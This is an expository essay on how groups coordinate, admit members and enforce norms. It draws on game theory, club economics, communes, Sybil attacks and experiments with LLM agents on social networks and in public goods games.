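A marker is more reliable when nobody gains by faking it. *Shared Norms and the Evolution of Ethnic Markers* (McElreath, Boyd and Richerson, 2003) argues that this is true of markers for norms that solve coordination problems. In the paper's model, people prefer partners with the same marker, and they copy the norms and markers of people who do well. Markers then evolve because they help people meet partners who follow the same norms.

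Suppose half the traders in a market follow one norm for settling debts and half follow another. A deal succeeds only if both sides follow the same norm, so traders who choose partners at random succeed half the time. By chance, 60% of those who follow the first norm wear red, and 60% of those who follow the second wear blue. If traders look for partners in their own colour, those who follow the first norm succeed 60% of the time if they wear red but only 40% of the time if they wear blue. As traders copy the more successful ones, more followers of the first norm wear red and more followers of the second wear blue. Colour then predicts a trader's norm more reliably, which makes it more valuable to wear the colour that matches one's norm.

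A follower of the second norm who wore red would only meet more people with whom his deals fail, but a defector in the donation game gains from looking like a cooperator. A marker can therefore be a reliable sign of how someone settles debts but a poor sign of whether he is generous.

Sanctions can make the two cases more alike. If disapproval is harsh enough to make donating the best reply to a donor, a refuser may still gain by faking the marker, but once he is among donors, he also has a reason to adopt their norm.

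Markers should be most useful near the borders between groups, where people often meet others with different norms. In the middle of a region where everyone settles debts the same way, a trader learns nothing new from seeing a red coat. In this account, markers could arise from small chance differences, though actual ethnic markers may have other origins too.

### Programs that read each other's code

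Even a reliable marker is only indirect evidence of how someone will act. A computer program has direct evidence if it can read its partner's source code, the text that determines what the partner does. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) explains that a tag has nothing to do with an agent's policy, so in a single game between two players, each gains by keeping the tag and refusing to cooperate. If cooperation depends on the policy itself, a player who changes the policy also changes how the other responds.

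The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium in 2004. Each player submits a program that takes the other player's program as input and then acts on the player's behalf. The two programs are a program equilibrium if neither player could get a higher payoff by submitting a different program while the other player's program stayed the same.

The simplest cooperative example is a program that cooperates if its partner's code is identical to its own and refuses otherwise. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot and traces it to work from the 1980s. In a donation game where a player who gives loses 1 point and the other player gains 3, two CliqueBots get 2 points each. A player who submits any other program against CliqueBot is refused and gets at most 0, so neither player gains by switching. This cooperation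 doesn't require repeated dealings, reputation or later punishment. Two programs that always refuse are also in equilibrium, so being able to read code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

CliqueBot's test defines a very narrow group. A partner that would act identically fails the test if its author added a comment or renamed a variable. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of two programs that refuse to cooperate with each other because one is written in C++ and the other in Python. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but someone would have to decide in advance which ones to include.

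A program could instead run its partner's code to see what the partner does. But if the partner does the same, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes. Barasz and colleagues avoid this with FairBot, a program that looks for a mathematical proof that its partner will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and refuses if it doesn't. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, no partner can exploit it.

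It isn't obvious what two FairBots will do, since each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. The answer comes from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Suppose a proof system that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove the statement "if there is a proof of S, then S is true". The theorem then guarantees that the system can prove S itself. The argument for two FairBots runs as follows:

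1. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates, and B the statement that the second does.
2. From the code, the first cooperates if there is a proof of B, and the second cooperates if there is a proof of A.
3. A proof of "A and B" would provide both of these proofs. So if "A and B" has a proof, it is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" therefore has a proof. Both programs find the proofs they need, and both cooperate.

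Because the argument depends only on what the programs do, two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different languages or use somewhat different proof systems.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it could refuse at no risk. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a waste and offer a stricter program, PrudentBot, which also requires proof that its partner would refuse to cooperate with a program that always refuses. PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate with each other, so they can belong to one group despite their different rules.

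| | An exact copy | The same program in another language | A program that always cooperates | A program that always refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Cooperates | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Refuses |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Refuses | Refuses |

Real programs can't search through proofs forever. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem* extends the result to programs with a limited search, as long as the limit is high enough. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) later checked results about such programs with Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs.

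Duclaux and colleagues also relax the assumption that programs see all of each other's code. An agent may only be able to question another, or may know only that both come from the same company. In their version, each program receives probabilities for which program it faces. If these probabilities never depend on the partner's actual program, the players are back in the original game, where both refuse. In experiments between this case and full visibility, more information about partners allowed more cooperation in equilibrium and led to more cooperation in a simulated population where successful programs spread.

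### Similar agents on Chirper.ai

LLM agents on a social network usually see only one another's posts and profiles. Every account on Chirper.ai, a platform similar to X, is an LLM agent. According to *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023), a human user writes a description of each agent, and the model then determines what the agent posts and whom it follows. Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, analysed 7 million English posts by 32,000 of these agents from April 2023 to May 2024.

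Researchers used a language model to turn each post into a list of 384 numbers, with similar posts getting similar numbers, and averaged these lists for each agent. They used an algorithm to divide the network of follows into communities. On average, agents were 1.22 times as similar to members of their own community as to randomly chosen outsiders.

The agents sorted only weakly by some traits. On a scale from 0 (random mixing) to 1 (complete separation), they scored 0.13 for political leaning, while Hashemi and Macy cite 0.58 for a human network. But by another measure, the agents were more politically polarised than people. None of these measures tests whether the agents share norms, because agents can post about the same subjects without expecting anything of one another.

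Similar agents may have chosen each other, or they may have become alike after connecting. To separate these explanations, Hashemi and Macy compared agents at the time of following. Agents were on average 1.91 times as similar to those they followed as to those they didn't, which suggests that choice played a part. But Hashemi and Macy don't say whether these averages excluded later posts. If not, the figure may partly reflect agents becoming more alike after connecting.

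Connected agents became about six times as similar over a year, including those that began without a description, which is evidence that they influenced each other. But the figure doesn't cover unconnected agents, which may have converged too. Software for detecting AI-written text identified the agents' posts more easily as the year went on, so they may all have been drifting toward a common style.

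Better records of timing would not fully solve the problem. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, give the example of two friends, Ian and Joey. If Joey jumps off a bridge and Ian does the same, Joey may have inspired him. But they may have become friends because they both like roller coasters, and the same love of thrills may have led each to jump on his own. If researchers cannot observe that love of thrills, Joey's jump predicts Ian's whether or not it influenced him. Shalizi and Thomas prove that observation alone can't separate the two explanations without strong assumptions. Hashemi and Macy call their work descriptive rather than causal.

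In *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents*, Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026) used a language model to score how masculine or feminine the language of about 20,000 Chirper agents was each week. They then modelled whom agents chose to follow separately from how the accounts they followed influenced their language. In the first eight weeks, a difference of one standard deviation between two agents' scores lowered the odds of a new follow by 17.5%. This preference for similar agents later disappeared and even reversed for a time. Between weeks 33 and 48, agents' language moved toward that of the accounts they followed.

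The results suggest that agents first chose similar accounts and later adapted to them. Fadaei and colleagues accounted for lasting differences between agents and for changes that affected all agents in the same week. But a hidden factor that changed over time and affected only some agents could still look like influence. The platform also switched underlying models around July 2023, which may have changed how agents wrote and whom they followed.

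Researchers can't make one person do something dangerous to see whether a friend copies it, but they can run the equivalent experiment on LLM agents by randomly assigning the accounts each agent follows. If the agents then became more like their assigned accounts than like others, their own choices of whom to follow could not be the reason.

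## Who is let in, and who is kept out?

An agent on a social network can usually follow another without the other's consent, but joining a group tends to require that both the applicant and the existing members agree.

Game theorists study these decisions with hedonic games, in which each agent cares only about who else is in its own group. Woeginger (2012), in *Core stability in hedonic coalition formation*, gives the standard definitions. Each agent ranks all the groups it could belong to, including a group of one. A partition divides the population into groups, with each agent in exactly one. A set of agents blocks a partition if every agent in the set would rather form a group with just the others in the set than stay in its current group. A partition is core stable if no set blocks it.

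### Three agents that cannot settle

Suppose agent 1 would rather pair with 2 than with 3, agent 2 would rather pair with 3 than with 1, and agent 3 would rather pair with 1 than with 2. Each prefers either pair to being alone or in a group of three. There are five possible partitions, and every one of them has a blocking pair:

| Partition | Who blocks it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| All three together | Any two | Both prefer a pair to the trio |
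| All three alone | Any two | Both prefer a pair to being alone |
| 1 with 2, and 3 alone | 2 and 3 | 2 prefers 3 to 1, and 3 prefers any partner to none |
| 2 with 3, and 1 alone | 3 and 1 | 3 prefers 1 to 2, and 1 prefers any partner to none |
| 3 with 1, and 2 alone | 1 and 2 | 1 prefers 2 to 3, and 2 prefers any partner to none |

If agents 1 and 2 start as a pair, agent 3 can lure 2 away. Then 1 can lure 3 away, and 2 can lure 1 away, which brings them back to the start. This can go on forever, although no agent makes a mistake or changes its preferences. If 1 and 2 could bind themselves to stay together, the pair would last, but 2 would have to turn down 3, which it prefers to 1.

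Some kinds of preferences always allow a stable partition. If all agents agree on which groups are better, the best group can form first. None of its members will want to leave, and the remaining agents can repeat the process. Woeginger also describes agents that see every other agent as a friend or an enemy. If they care most about having many friends in their group, a stable partition always exists and is easy to find. If they care most about avoiding enemies, one still exists, but finding it requires finding the largest set of mutual friends, which no known method can do quickly for every large population.

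Under core stability, any set of agents can leave together to form a group that excludes everyone else. Other definitions allow only one agent to move at a time. *Existence of Stability in Hedonic Coalition Formation Games* (2012) calls a partition Nash stable if no agent would gain by moving to another group or going off alone. *The Coalitional Switch off Game of Service Providers* (2012) points out that this definition suits groups that anyone can join without permission. Individual stability is easier to satisfy because any member of the receiving group can block a move that would make them worse off.

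If agent A wants to be with agent B, but B wants to be alone, open groups never settle, because A keeps joining B and B keeps leaving. If B can refuse A, they stay apart and the partition is individually stable.

### How many members a club should have

A group may need to limit its numbers even if every applicant is welcome. *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (Buchanan, 1965) considers things that people share but that become crowded, such as a swimming pool. Each new member lowers the others' dues but leaves them less room to swim.

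Suppose a pool costs 1,000 a year, and each swimmer loses enjoyment worth 10 for every member. With n members, each pays 1,000/n in dues and loses 10n to crowding. The total is 250 with five members, 200 with ten and 250 again with twenty, so ten is the best size. The tenth member saves each of the others about 11 in dues and takes away 10 in enjoyment. An eleventh would save them only about 9. In general, a club should stop growing when one more member would save the others less in dues than they would lose to crowding.

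The best number of members also depends on the size of the pool. Suppose a larger pool costs 1,600 and halves the crowding. With ten members, fees and crowding together would cost each member 210, so they should keep the small pool. But with eighteen members, the large pool would bring that total down to 179 each. The Fraser Institute's *Clubs and Externalities* (2023) explains that a club therefore has to choose its facilities and its membership together.

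Buchanan assumed for simplicity that all members were identical, so his example shows how many members to have but not which applicants to choose. He also noted that the theory doesn't apply to people who join for camaraderie. In a group that shares norms, how much a new member adds depends on how that member behaves.

### Why a group might make membership costly

Some religious groups require unusual clothing or forbid ordinary pleasures. In *Sacrifice and Stigma*, Iannaccone (1992) argued that such demands can leave members better off even though the demands themselves produce nothing. He treated religion as a club whose members each benefit more when the others take part more, so its main problem is free riders, who enjoy what others contribute but give little themselves.

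Demanding sacrifices from members could reduce free riding by keeping free riders from joining and by making life outside the group less rewarding, so that members put more into the group. But people may also join strict groups just because they like strictness, which is hard to rule out in real congregations. *Endogenous Group Formation Via Unproductive Costs* (Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues, 2013) therefore tested the argument in a laboratory, with 120 students and no shared beliefs.

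The students played a public goods game in groups of four, with ten tokens each. Every token contributed paid 0.40 to each member. Before playing, students chose how much a kept token would be worth, from 0.95 down to 0.55. The researchers grouped students who had made similar choices and set each group's value for a kept token to the average of its members' choices. Nobody received the money students lost through a lower value.

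A low rate doesn't reduce the earnings of a student who gives away all ten tokens, but one who keeps them all earns 4 less at a rate of 0.55 than at 0.95. Free riding still earns more than giving, though the gap is smaller at the lower rate. If the other three give everything, a student who does the same earns 16, while one who gives nothing earns 21.5 at the higher rate and 17.5 at the lower.

The researchers identified free riders by asking students how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the others. Free riders chose a rate below 0.95 only about 16% of the time, compared with 42–59% for other types of student. In the final round, members of the costlier groups, those with a rate below 0.95, gave an average of 4.75 tokens, compared with 1.40 in the other groups. Average earnings were slightly higher in the costlier groups, but the difference was not significant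 in every round, and their members ran a greater risk of ending up worse off. So costly demands can screen out many free riders even without religion, though some still get in.

### Evidence from communes

Communes are a good place to test this argument outside the laboratory, because members share the work and can be tempted to leave it to others. In 2003, Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler published a study of 83 nineteenth-century American communes. They used historical records to count the sacrifices each commune required, such as giving up certain foods or limiting contact with outsiders, and compared the count with how long the commune lasted.

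Religious communes made more than twice as many demands on their members as secular ones. Religious communes with more demands tended to last longer, but the number of demands made no clear difference to how long secular communes lasted.

Screening alone doesn't explain this contrast, because having to give up alcohol should deter free riders from a socialist commune as much as from a religious one. *Cost do not Explain Trust among Secular Groups* (2018) compared eleven secular groups, including four American fraternities that make heavy demands, and likewise found no evident relationship between a group's demands and trust. It suggests that demands build trust only when they come with repeated rituals and supernatural beliefs, but a comparison of secular groups can't test this.

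It is also hard to tell whether the demands caused religious communes to last. A commune whose members were already devoted could ask more of them without losing them. A commune that lasted fifty years had more time to add rules than one that failed after two, and it probably left more records of its rules. Communes also differed in size and wealth, which may have affected how long they lasted.

In *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006) tested whether religion and other characteristics helped modern communes survive. They cite an earlier study of 143 communes founded before 1900, in which 63% of the religious communes lasted ten years but only 17% of the secular ones did. Few such studies had controlled for other differences between communes. Bader and colleagues took 454 communes listed in a 1995 directory and checked which still existed in 2000. Of the religious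 communes, 86% had survived, compared with 78% of the others. After the researchers controlled for age, size, land ownership and several other characteristics, religion no longer had a significant effect. Joining fees and income-sharing requirements had no significant effect either. Communes that owned their land had 2.5 times the odds of surviving of those that didn't.

They conclude that religion has no simple, direct effect on survival, but the evidence is too weak to establish this. Only 85 of the communes had disbanded, and missing data reduced the main analysis to 233 communes. The best estimate from that analysis is that a joining fee doubles the odds of survival, but with so few cases this could be due to chance. A joining fee is also a much milder demand than celibacy or cutting ties with one's family. The modern data therefore don't settle Iannaccone's argument, and the best evidence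 that required sacrifices screen out free riders still comes from the laboratory experiment.

Members can also judge applicants directly. Aimone and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment by Ahn and others in which members voted on whom to admit after seeing applicants' past contributions. Such votes can raise contributions, but only if applicants can't hide their records.

### When a new name costs nothing

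Online, people can often escape a bad record by registering under a new name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes a woman who invented an eating disorder to win sympathy in an online support group. When the members found out, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and when that group banished her, she moved to another.

In the model, players from a large population are paired at random in each round. They play a game equivalent to the donation game, in which each player chooses whether to give up 1 point so that the other gains 2. Some players leave each round and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see what each name has done, but not who is using it.

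If names are permanent, players can help everyone except those who broke the rule in the previous round, and cooperation is nearly complete. If players can change names at will, a player can refuse to help, gain 1, and return under a new name as a trusted newcomer. The group could threaten to stop all cooperation after a single refusal, but then one mistake or troublemaker would end cooperation for everyone.

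The group can instead require newcomers to always help established members, who sometimes refuse to help them in return. A cheat who comes back under a new name risks a payoff of -1 in the next round instead of 1. If a tenth of the players leave each round, established members have to refuse newcomers about 58% of the time to make cheating unprofitable. These refusals make the average payoff about 5% lower than under full cooperation. If a quarter leave each round, the average payoff is 14% lower.

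Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium does much better than one in which members treat newcomers badly. Because the group can't tell genuine newcomers from returning cheats, it has to treat both badly enough to deter the cheats. In practice, when strangers traded cards for the game *Magic* online, the trader without a reputation had to send a card first and trust the other to send one back.

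An entry fee can replace these dues, but a fee large enough to deter the rich may exclude the poor. For example, if money matters a hundred times less to a rich player than to a poor one, and cheating gains a player 1, the fee must exceed 100 to deter the rich player. But if players stay for ten rounds on average, a poor player can expect to gain only about 10 from joining, so the fee keeps that player out.

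### Members that can be copied

The cheats in Friedman and Resnick's model use one name at a time, whereas in a Sybil attack one party uses many at once. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed that without a central authority to certify identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions, such as that all participants have equal resources. If a network admits anyone whose computer solves a puzzle, for example, someone with a hundred times the usual computing power can obtain a hundred identities.

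People have long created fake accounts, but keeping many of them active takes work or accomplices. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that an operator of AI agents needs only enough computing power to do this. Probation periods are also a weaker deterrent against AI agents, since a hundred copies can wait one out at the same time.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists creating false consensus, manipulating reputations and planting norms among the possible uses of fake identities. If a group of 100 changes its convention once 25% of members are committed to a new one, an operator could change it by adding 34 committed copies of an agent (34 of 134 members). To win a majority vote, the operator would need 101 copies if all the original members voted, but only 31 if 30 of them did. If members also vote on admissions, the copies could then let in more copies.

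Relatively few people can already own large numbers of agents. *Risks and Controls* reports that Moltbook had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could confirm only about 17,000 human owners. If those were all the owners, each had about 88 agents on average. Many of these agents may also be inactive. Ruan (2026), in *Governance by Design*, cites a study in which only 12% of the site's roughly 770,000 registered agents were active during the study period.

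When one operator owns many agents, it is hard to decide how many votes they should get, even if the operator is not attacking the group. If every copy has a vote, operators can buy votes by paying for more computing power. If all copies share one vote, agents that have since acquired different memories and duties cannot vote separately. Even agents with different owners may not vote independently. In the naming-game experiments, populations running the same model often settled on the same name, so a hundred votes from one model may be little more informative than a few.

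Duplicate accounts can also hide inequality within a group. Suppose nine members hold 10 units each and a tenth holds 90. If the tenth spreads her holdings evenly over nine accounts, the group appears to have eighteen members with equal holdings. Yaish, Chemaya and colleagues (2025), in *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity*, prove that such fake identities can distort many popular measures of inequality, including the Gini coefficient.

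A group can limit the damage from fake accounts by basing reputation on a network of who trusts whom. *AgentValve* (2026) proposes this for open markets where any AI agent can register and sell services. If fake agents could raise one another's reputations, and clients paid more to agents with better reputations, the clients' losses would have no limit. With a trust network, fake agents can still vouch for one another as much as they like, but the losses they can cause depend on how much trust honest participants place in them. An honest newcomer whom nobody trusts yet is also at a disadvantage, much as in Friedman and Resnick's model.

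### What a credential can prove

Certification by a trusted authority is the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks entirely. But *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur gave no method for making sure each party gets only one certificate.

Friedman and Resnick propose an identifier that a person can obtain only once for each community. It relies on a cryptographic technique called a blind signature, which they explain using an envelope:

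1. The applicant writes a new pseudonym on a sheet of paper, seals it in an envelope with carbon paper, and signs the outside with her real name.
2. The issuer checks that she has not already had an identifier for this community, then signs the unopened envelope. The carbon paper copies the issuer's signature onto the sheet.
3. The applicant takes out the sheet and shows it to the community.

The issuer learns that she has a pseudonym but not which one, and the community never learns her name. But if she uses the pseudonym at once, the issuer may guess from the timing that it is hers, so she should wait a random period first. She can still register under ordinary names, but members have reason to refuse anyone who does.

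The scheme works only if the issuer can tell people apart. Proof-of-personhood systems do this with biometric data, such as a body scan, or with evidence of social ties. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) notes that neither method works for AI agents, which have no body and cost almost nothing to copy. It adds that no current standard guarantees that AI voters are distinct.

The same paper suggests identifying agents by a fingerprint of their model, a statement from their operator, or a deposit they could lose. But unrelated agents may run the same model, so a fingerprint could lump them together. A dishonest operator can make a false statement, and deposits, like entry fees, favour the rich.

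Another approach is to identify each agent's owner. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) requires a verified legal person or company behind each agent, and uses cryptography so that the owner's identity can stay private during the check. This makes fake identities harder to create and gives members someone to hold responsible. But an owner can still have several agents, so a group that wants one vote per owner would have to count owners rather than agents.

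None of these credentials shows how an agent will behave:

| Credential | What it can show | What it reveals | What it doesn't prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee or deposit | Someone paid | Perhaps the payer's account | That the payer has no other identities |
| Legal identity check | A person or company answers for the account | The owner's identity, at least to the checker | That the owner runs only one agent |
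| Proof of personhood | A distinct human enrolled | Biometric data or social ties, at least to the checker | That the human, and not an AI agent, is using the account |
| Once-only identifier | The person has no other such identifier in the community | To the issuer, that the person has one | That the person hasn't lent it to someone else |
| Agent's digital key | A holder of the key signed the message | Which messages used the same key | That only one copy holds the key |

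*AI Identity* explains that hundreds of copies of an agent can present the same key, each drawing on the reputation the others have earned. Tying the key to one running instance on secure hardware would prevent this. But even a genuine agent with a valid key may be following an attacker's instructions instead of its owner's. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) adds that an operator may swap the model behind an identity, and an owner may deny responsibility for what an agent did. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) notes that existing work has not fully solved the problem of verifiably linking an agent's user, its code and whoever is responsible for it.

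Before admitting an AI agent, a group could also put copies of it through hundreds of simulated disputes, which would be impractical with a human applicant. The results would be useful only if the agent behaved the same way outside the test and the group could check that the agent it admitted had the same model, instructions and memory as the tested copies.

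## What keeps members following the norms?

An agent that behaves well to get into a group may behave differently once inside. One reason to keep behaving well is that it will have to deal with the same members again.

### The threat of losing a partner

Suppose two players repeat the donation game, with cost c and benefit b. After each round, they play another with probability w. Each player helps until the other refuses, and then refuses forever.

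If both follow this strategy, each gains b − c per round. They play 1/(1 − w) rounds on average, so each can expect (b − c)/(1 − w) in total. A player who refuses at the start gains b once and nothing after that. Helping is at least as good as refusing if

(b − c)/(1 − w) ≥ b,

which simplifies to w ≥ c/b.

In the code-checking example, c is 1 hour and b is 3, so c/b is one third. If two colleagues have a 50% chance of meeting again, each can expect to gain 4 hours if both keep helping, while one who refuses gains 3. If the chance is 25%, helping gains each of them only about 2.7 hours, so the threat of losing future help is too weak to stop them from refusing.

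Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee cooperation, because two players who always refuse to cooperate are also in equilibrium, no matter how likely they are to meet again. The threat also fails against a partner who can return under a new name.

The same threat can work in the four-member public goods game. If all members stop contributing forever once anyone holds back, a member who holds back gets 25 instead of 20 in that round, then 10 in each later round. The threat therefore works if w is at least one third. With twenty members, w has to be at least 0.47, which is not much harder to achieve.

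Mistakes are a bigger problem. If each member has a 1% chance per round of accidentally failing to contribute, the first accident comes after about fifty rounds on average in a pair, but after only five or six in a group of twenty. Cooperation then ends for everyone. Penalizing only the offender avoids this, though some member has to impose the penalty. Many lasting groups keep the first penalty mild so that an honest mistake does little harm to the person or AI agent who made it.

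### Who pays for punishing?

A member who punishes someone may lose time, a friendship or a customer. All members benefit if the penalty deters others, so each would prefer someone else to do the punishing. Axelrod examined this problem in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), using a simulation he called the norms game.

Twenty players get chances to cheat. A player who cheats gains 3 points, and each of the others loses 1. Each chance has its own risk of being seen, which applies separately to each of the other players. A player's boldness is the highest risk at which it will cheat, and its vengefulness is the probability that it punishes a cheat it has seen. When a player punishes a cheat, the cheat loses 9 points and the punisher loses 2. Players with high scores have more offspring, which inherit both traits apart from occasional mutations.

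In a game with twenty players, even a little vengefulness deters cheating. If each of the other nineteen has a 50% chance of seeing a player cheat and a 10% chance of punishing cheating it sees, the cheat can expect about one punishment. It loses 8.6 points on average, more than the 3 it gains by cheating. But players that punish score lower than those that leave punishing to others, so vengefulness declines over the generations. Cheating then raises a player's score again, and the norm collapses.

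Axelrod's remedy was a metanorm, a norm of punishing those who fail to punish. In his metanorms game, a player who sees a cheat and does nothing can be seen and punished in turn, with the same losses for punisher and punished as before. With the numbers above, not punishing a cheat saves a player 2 points but loses it 8.1 on average. The norm held in all five of Axelrod's runs, but vengefulness has to be high enough at the start. If it were only 1%, players would lose 0.8 points on average by not punishing, less than the 2 they save. The metanorm can therefore protect a norm that players already enforce, but it can't easily create one.

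José Manuel Galán and Luis Izquierdo rebuilt the simulation in 2005 and found that they could get the opposite results by running it for longer than Axelrod's 100 generations, slightly changing the parameters, or changing arbitrary assumptions. One questionable assumption is that a single trait controls both punishing cheats and punishing those who fail to punish them. A player in the metanorms game can't do one without the other, so the model leaves out the question of who enforces the metanorm.

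Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd offered another answer to that question in 2001. If most people obey a norm, few need punishing, so people gain little by not punishing. Even fewer people need punishing for failing to punish others, so people gain even less by not punishing them. At some level of this chain, the gain is so small that a slight tendency to copy the majority outweighs it, and that is enough to support enforcement at the levels below.

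Researchers also use "metanorm" more broadly, for any informal rule about how to enforce norms. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* notes that these rules vary substantially across societies, which suggests that people learn them. Anagnou and Salge report that LLM agents can also evolve metanorms of Axelrod's kind.

### Punishment can uphold almost any rule

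In their 1992 paper *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*, Boyd and Peter Richerson showed that if members punish anyone who breaks a rule, and also anyone who fails to punish, they can keep almost any costly behaviour stable, whether or not it benefits the group.

Suppose a group of twenty requires each member to spend an hour a day on a ritual. Anyone who skips it is scolded for ten minutes by each of the nineteen others, which takes more than three hours in all, so everyone performs the ritual. Nobody then has to scold, and being willing to do so takes members almost no time. The same threat could sustain a useful norm, such as spending the hour cleaning the well, or a harmful one, such as spending it tormenting a neighbour.

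A norm's long survival is therefore weak evidence that it does any good. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) note that norms can preserve inefficient economic systems or unfair discrimination. Punishment explains why members follow such norms, but not why some groups have better norms than others. One possible explanation is that people leave groups with bad norms for groups with better ones.

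### Choosing a group with sanctions

Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach (2006) tested whether people would join a group whose members could punish them. In each of 30 rounds, players chose between two groups and then played a public goods game with the others in their group. Each player had 20 tokens to keep or contribute, and the organiser multiplied contributions by 1.6 before sharing them equally. In one of the groups, members could then spend one token to punish another member by taking three tokens from them, or to reward them by giving them one.

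These prices make punishment effective. In a group of seven, each contributed token returns only 0.23 to its giver, so a member who keeps all 20 tokens gains about 15. The six others can cancel that gain by spending just over five tokens between them.

Most players started in the group without sanctions. By the end, 93% were in the group with sanctions, and its members contributed almost everything they had. The players who moved gave up the chance to free ride without being punished, but they gained partners who contributed.

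In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave LLM agents a similar choice. Seven agents running the same model played for 15 rounds. They could see everyone's past choices and earnings but could not tell who was who, because their labels changed every round. They could not talk to one another. Some of the models were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

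| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Share choosing the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, in the 2006 experiment | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 |
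| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

The reasoning models contributed less than the others. An o1-mini agent explained that its group could not enforce cooperation, so the agent could maximise its payoff by contributing nothing. A Llama agent wrote that a large contribution might influence how others rewarded or punished it.

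The paper's title suggests that reasoning undermines cooperation, but the evidence is mixed. The o3-mini agents contributed more when they reasoned with more effort, although the high-effort figure comes from a single run. All the reasoning models also came from OpenAI, so something else in their training may explain the difference. Larger contributions didn't always make agents better off. The high-effort o3-mini agents earned an average of 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 each would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished.

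Every model used rewards more than punishments, whereas people did the reverse. But the four models without extended reasoning produced no free riders, which Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues define as agents that contribute five tokens or fewer. These models' groups show that LLM agents can cooperate with little punishment, but not how the same agents would respond to a member that persistently refused to contribute.

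Anagnou and Salge point out that the prompt told agents they were in a "public goods game", which a model is likely to recognise from its training data. The prompt also explained how payoffs worked but didn't tell agents to maximise them. An agent may therefore have been doing what its training suggested was appropriate in such a game rather than responding to the payoffs. However, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found similar behaviour in Llama 3.3 and o1-mini when they changed the game's parameters or presented it as a story.

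Later experiments cast further doubt on whether punishment works among LLM agents as it does among people. According to *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), allowing punishment raises people's final-round contributions by about twelve tokens, but it did not raise contributions among LLM agents of any size tested. Agents that contributed more also received more punishment. In the models with the strongest pattern, it appeared in the first round, so it can't have been retaliation for earlier punishments.

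The effect of punishment may depend on the model. Anagnou and Salge describe a repeated donation game in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents punished sparingly and scored somewhat higher when punishment was available, while Gemini 1.5 Flash agents punished too much and lost resources.

LLM agents may also be reluctant to write punishment into their own rules. *Internal vs. External* (2026) compared rules that agents agreed on through discussion with rules that an outside program developed by trial and error. In one public goods game, the program arrived at a rule that agents should spend a token to punish anyone who had contributed less than 10 in the previous round. In another, the agents agreed on a minimum contribution of 1% of their wealth and declared that any shortfall would be deducted automatically. But the simulation had no way to deduct it, so agents could ignore the rule.

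Groups can also make cheating impossible instead of punishing it. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a marketplace of 18 agents in which a mediator guaranteed both sides of each trade. This worked better than costly punishment or a court that checked complaints against a public record. Prevention also did better in the paper's own experiments. A mediator removes the problem of who bears the burden of punishing, but members have to trust it, and it can only guarantee conduct it can check.

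### Agreeing on what counts as a breach

Members who are willing to punish also need to agree on what to punish. Traders, for example, might deter cheating by boycotting cheats, but only if most of them join in. If only half of them think late delivery is cheating, those who boycott a late supplier lose a source of goods while he goes on selling to the rest. A trader who expects this won't join a boycott even if she is sure the supplier did wrong.

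The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast argue that enforcement by ordinary members depends on a shared classification of conduct as acceptable or punishable. The classification has to let members predict what others will punish, so that each can expect support when joining in the punishment. It can do this even if some members would have chosen a different classification.

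On this view, a group's norms cover almost everything its members do. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reading the Room*, which Hadfield co-wrote, that "you may read what you like" is as much a norm as a ban on blasphemous books. In a town with the permissive norm, someone who scolds a neighbour for her choice of book breaks that norm.

*Punish and Voice* reports an experiment that compared groups of people who could punish one another, send messages about the norm, or do both. It concluded that punishment raises cooperation when members combine it with the messages. Someone who is only fined may not know whether he broke a rule or annoyed a rival.

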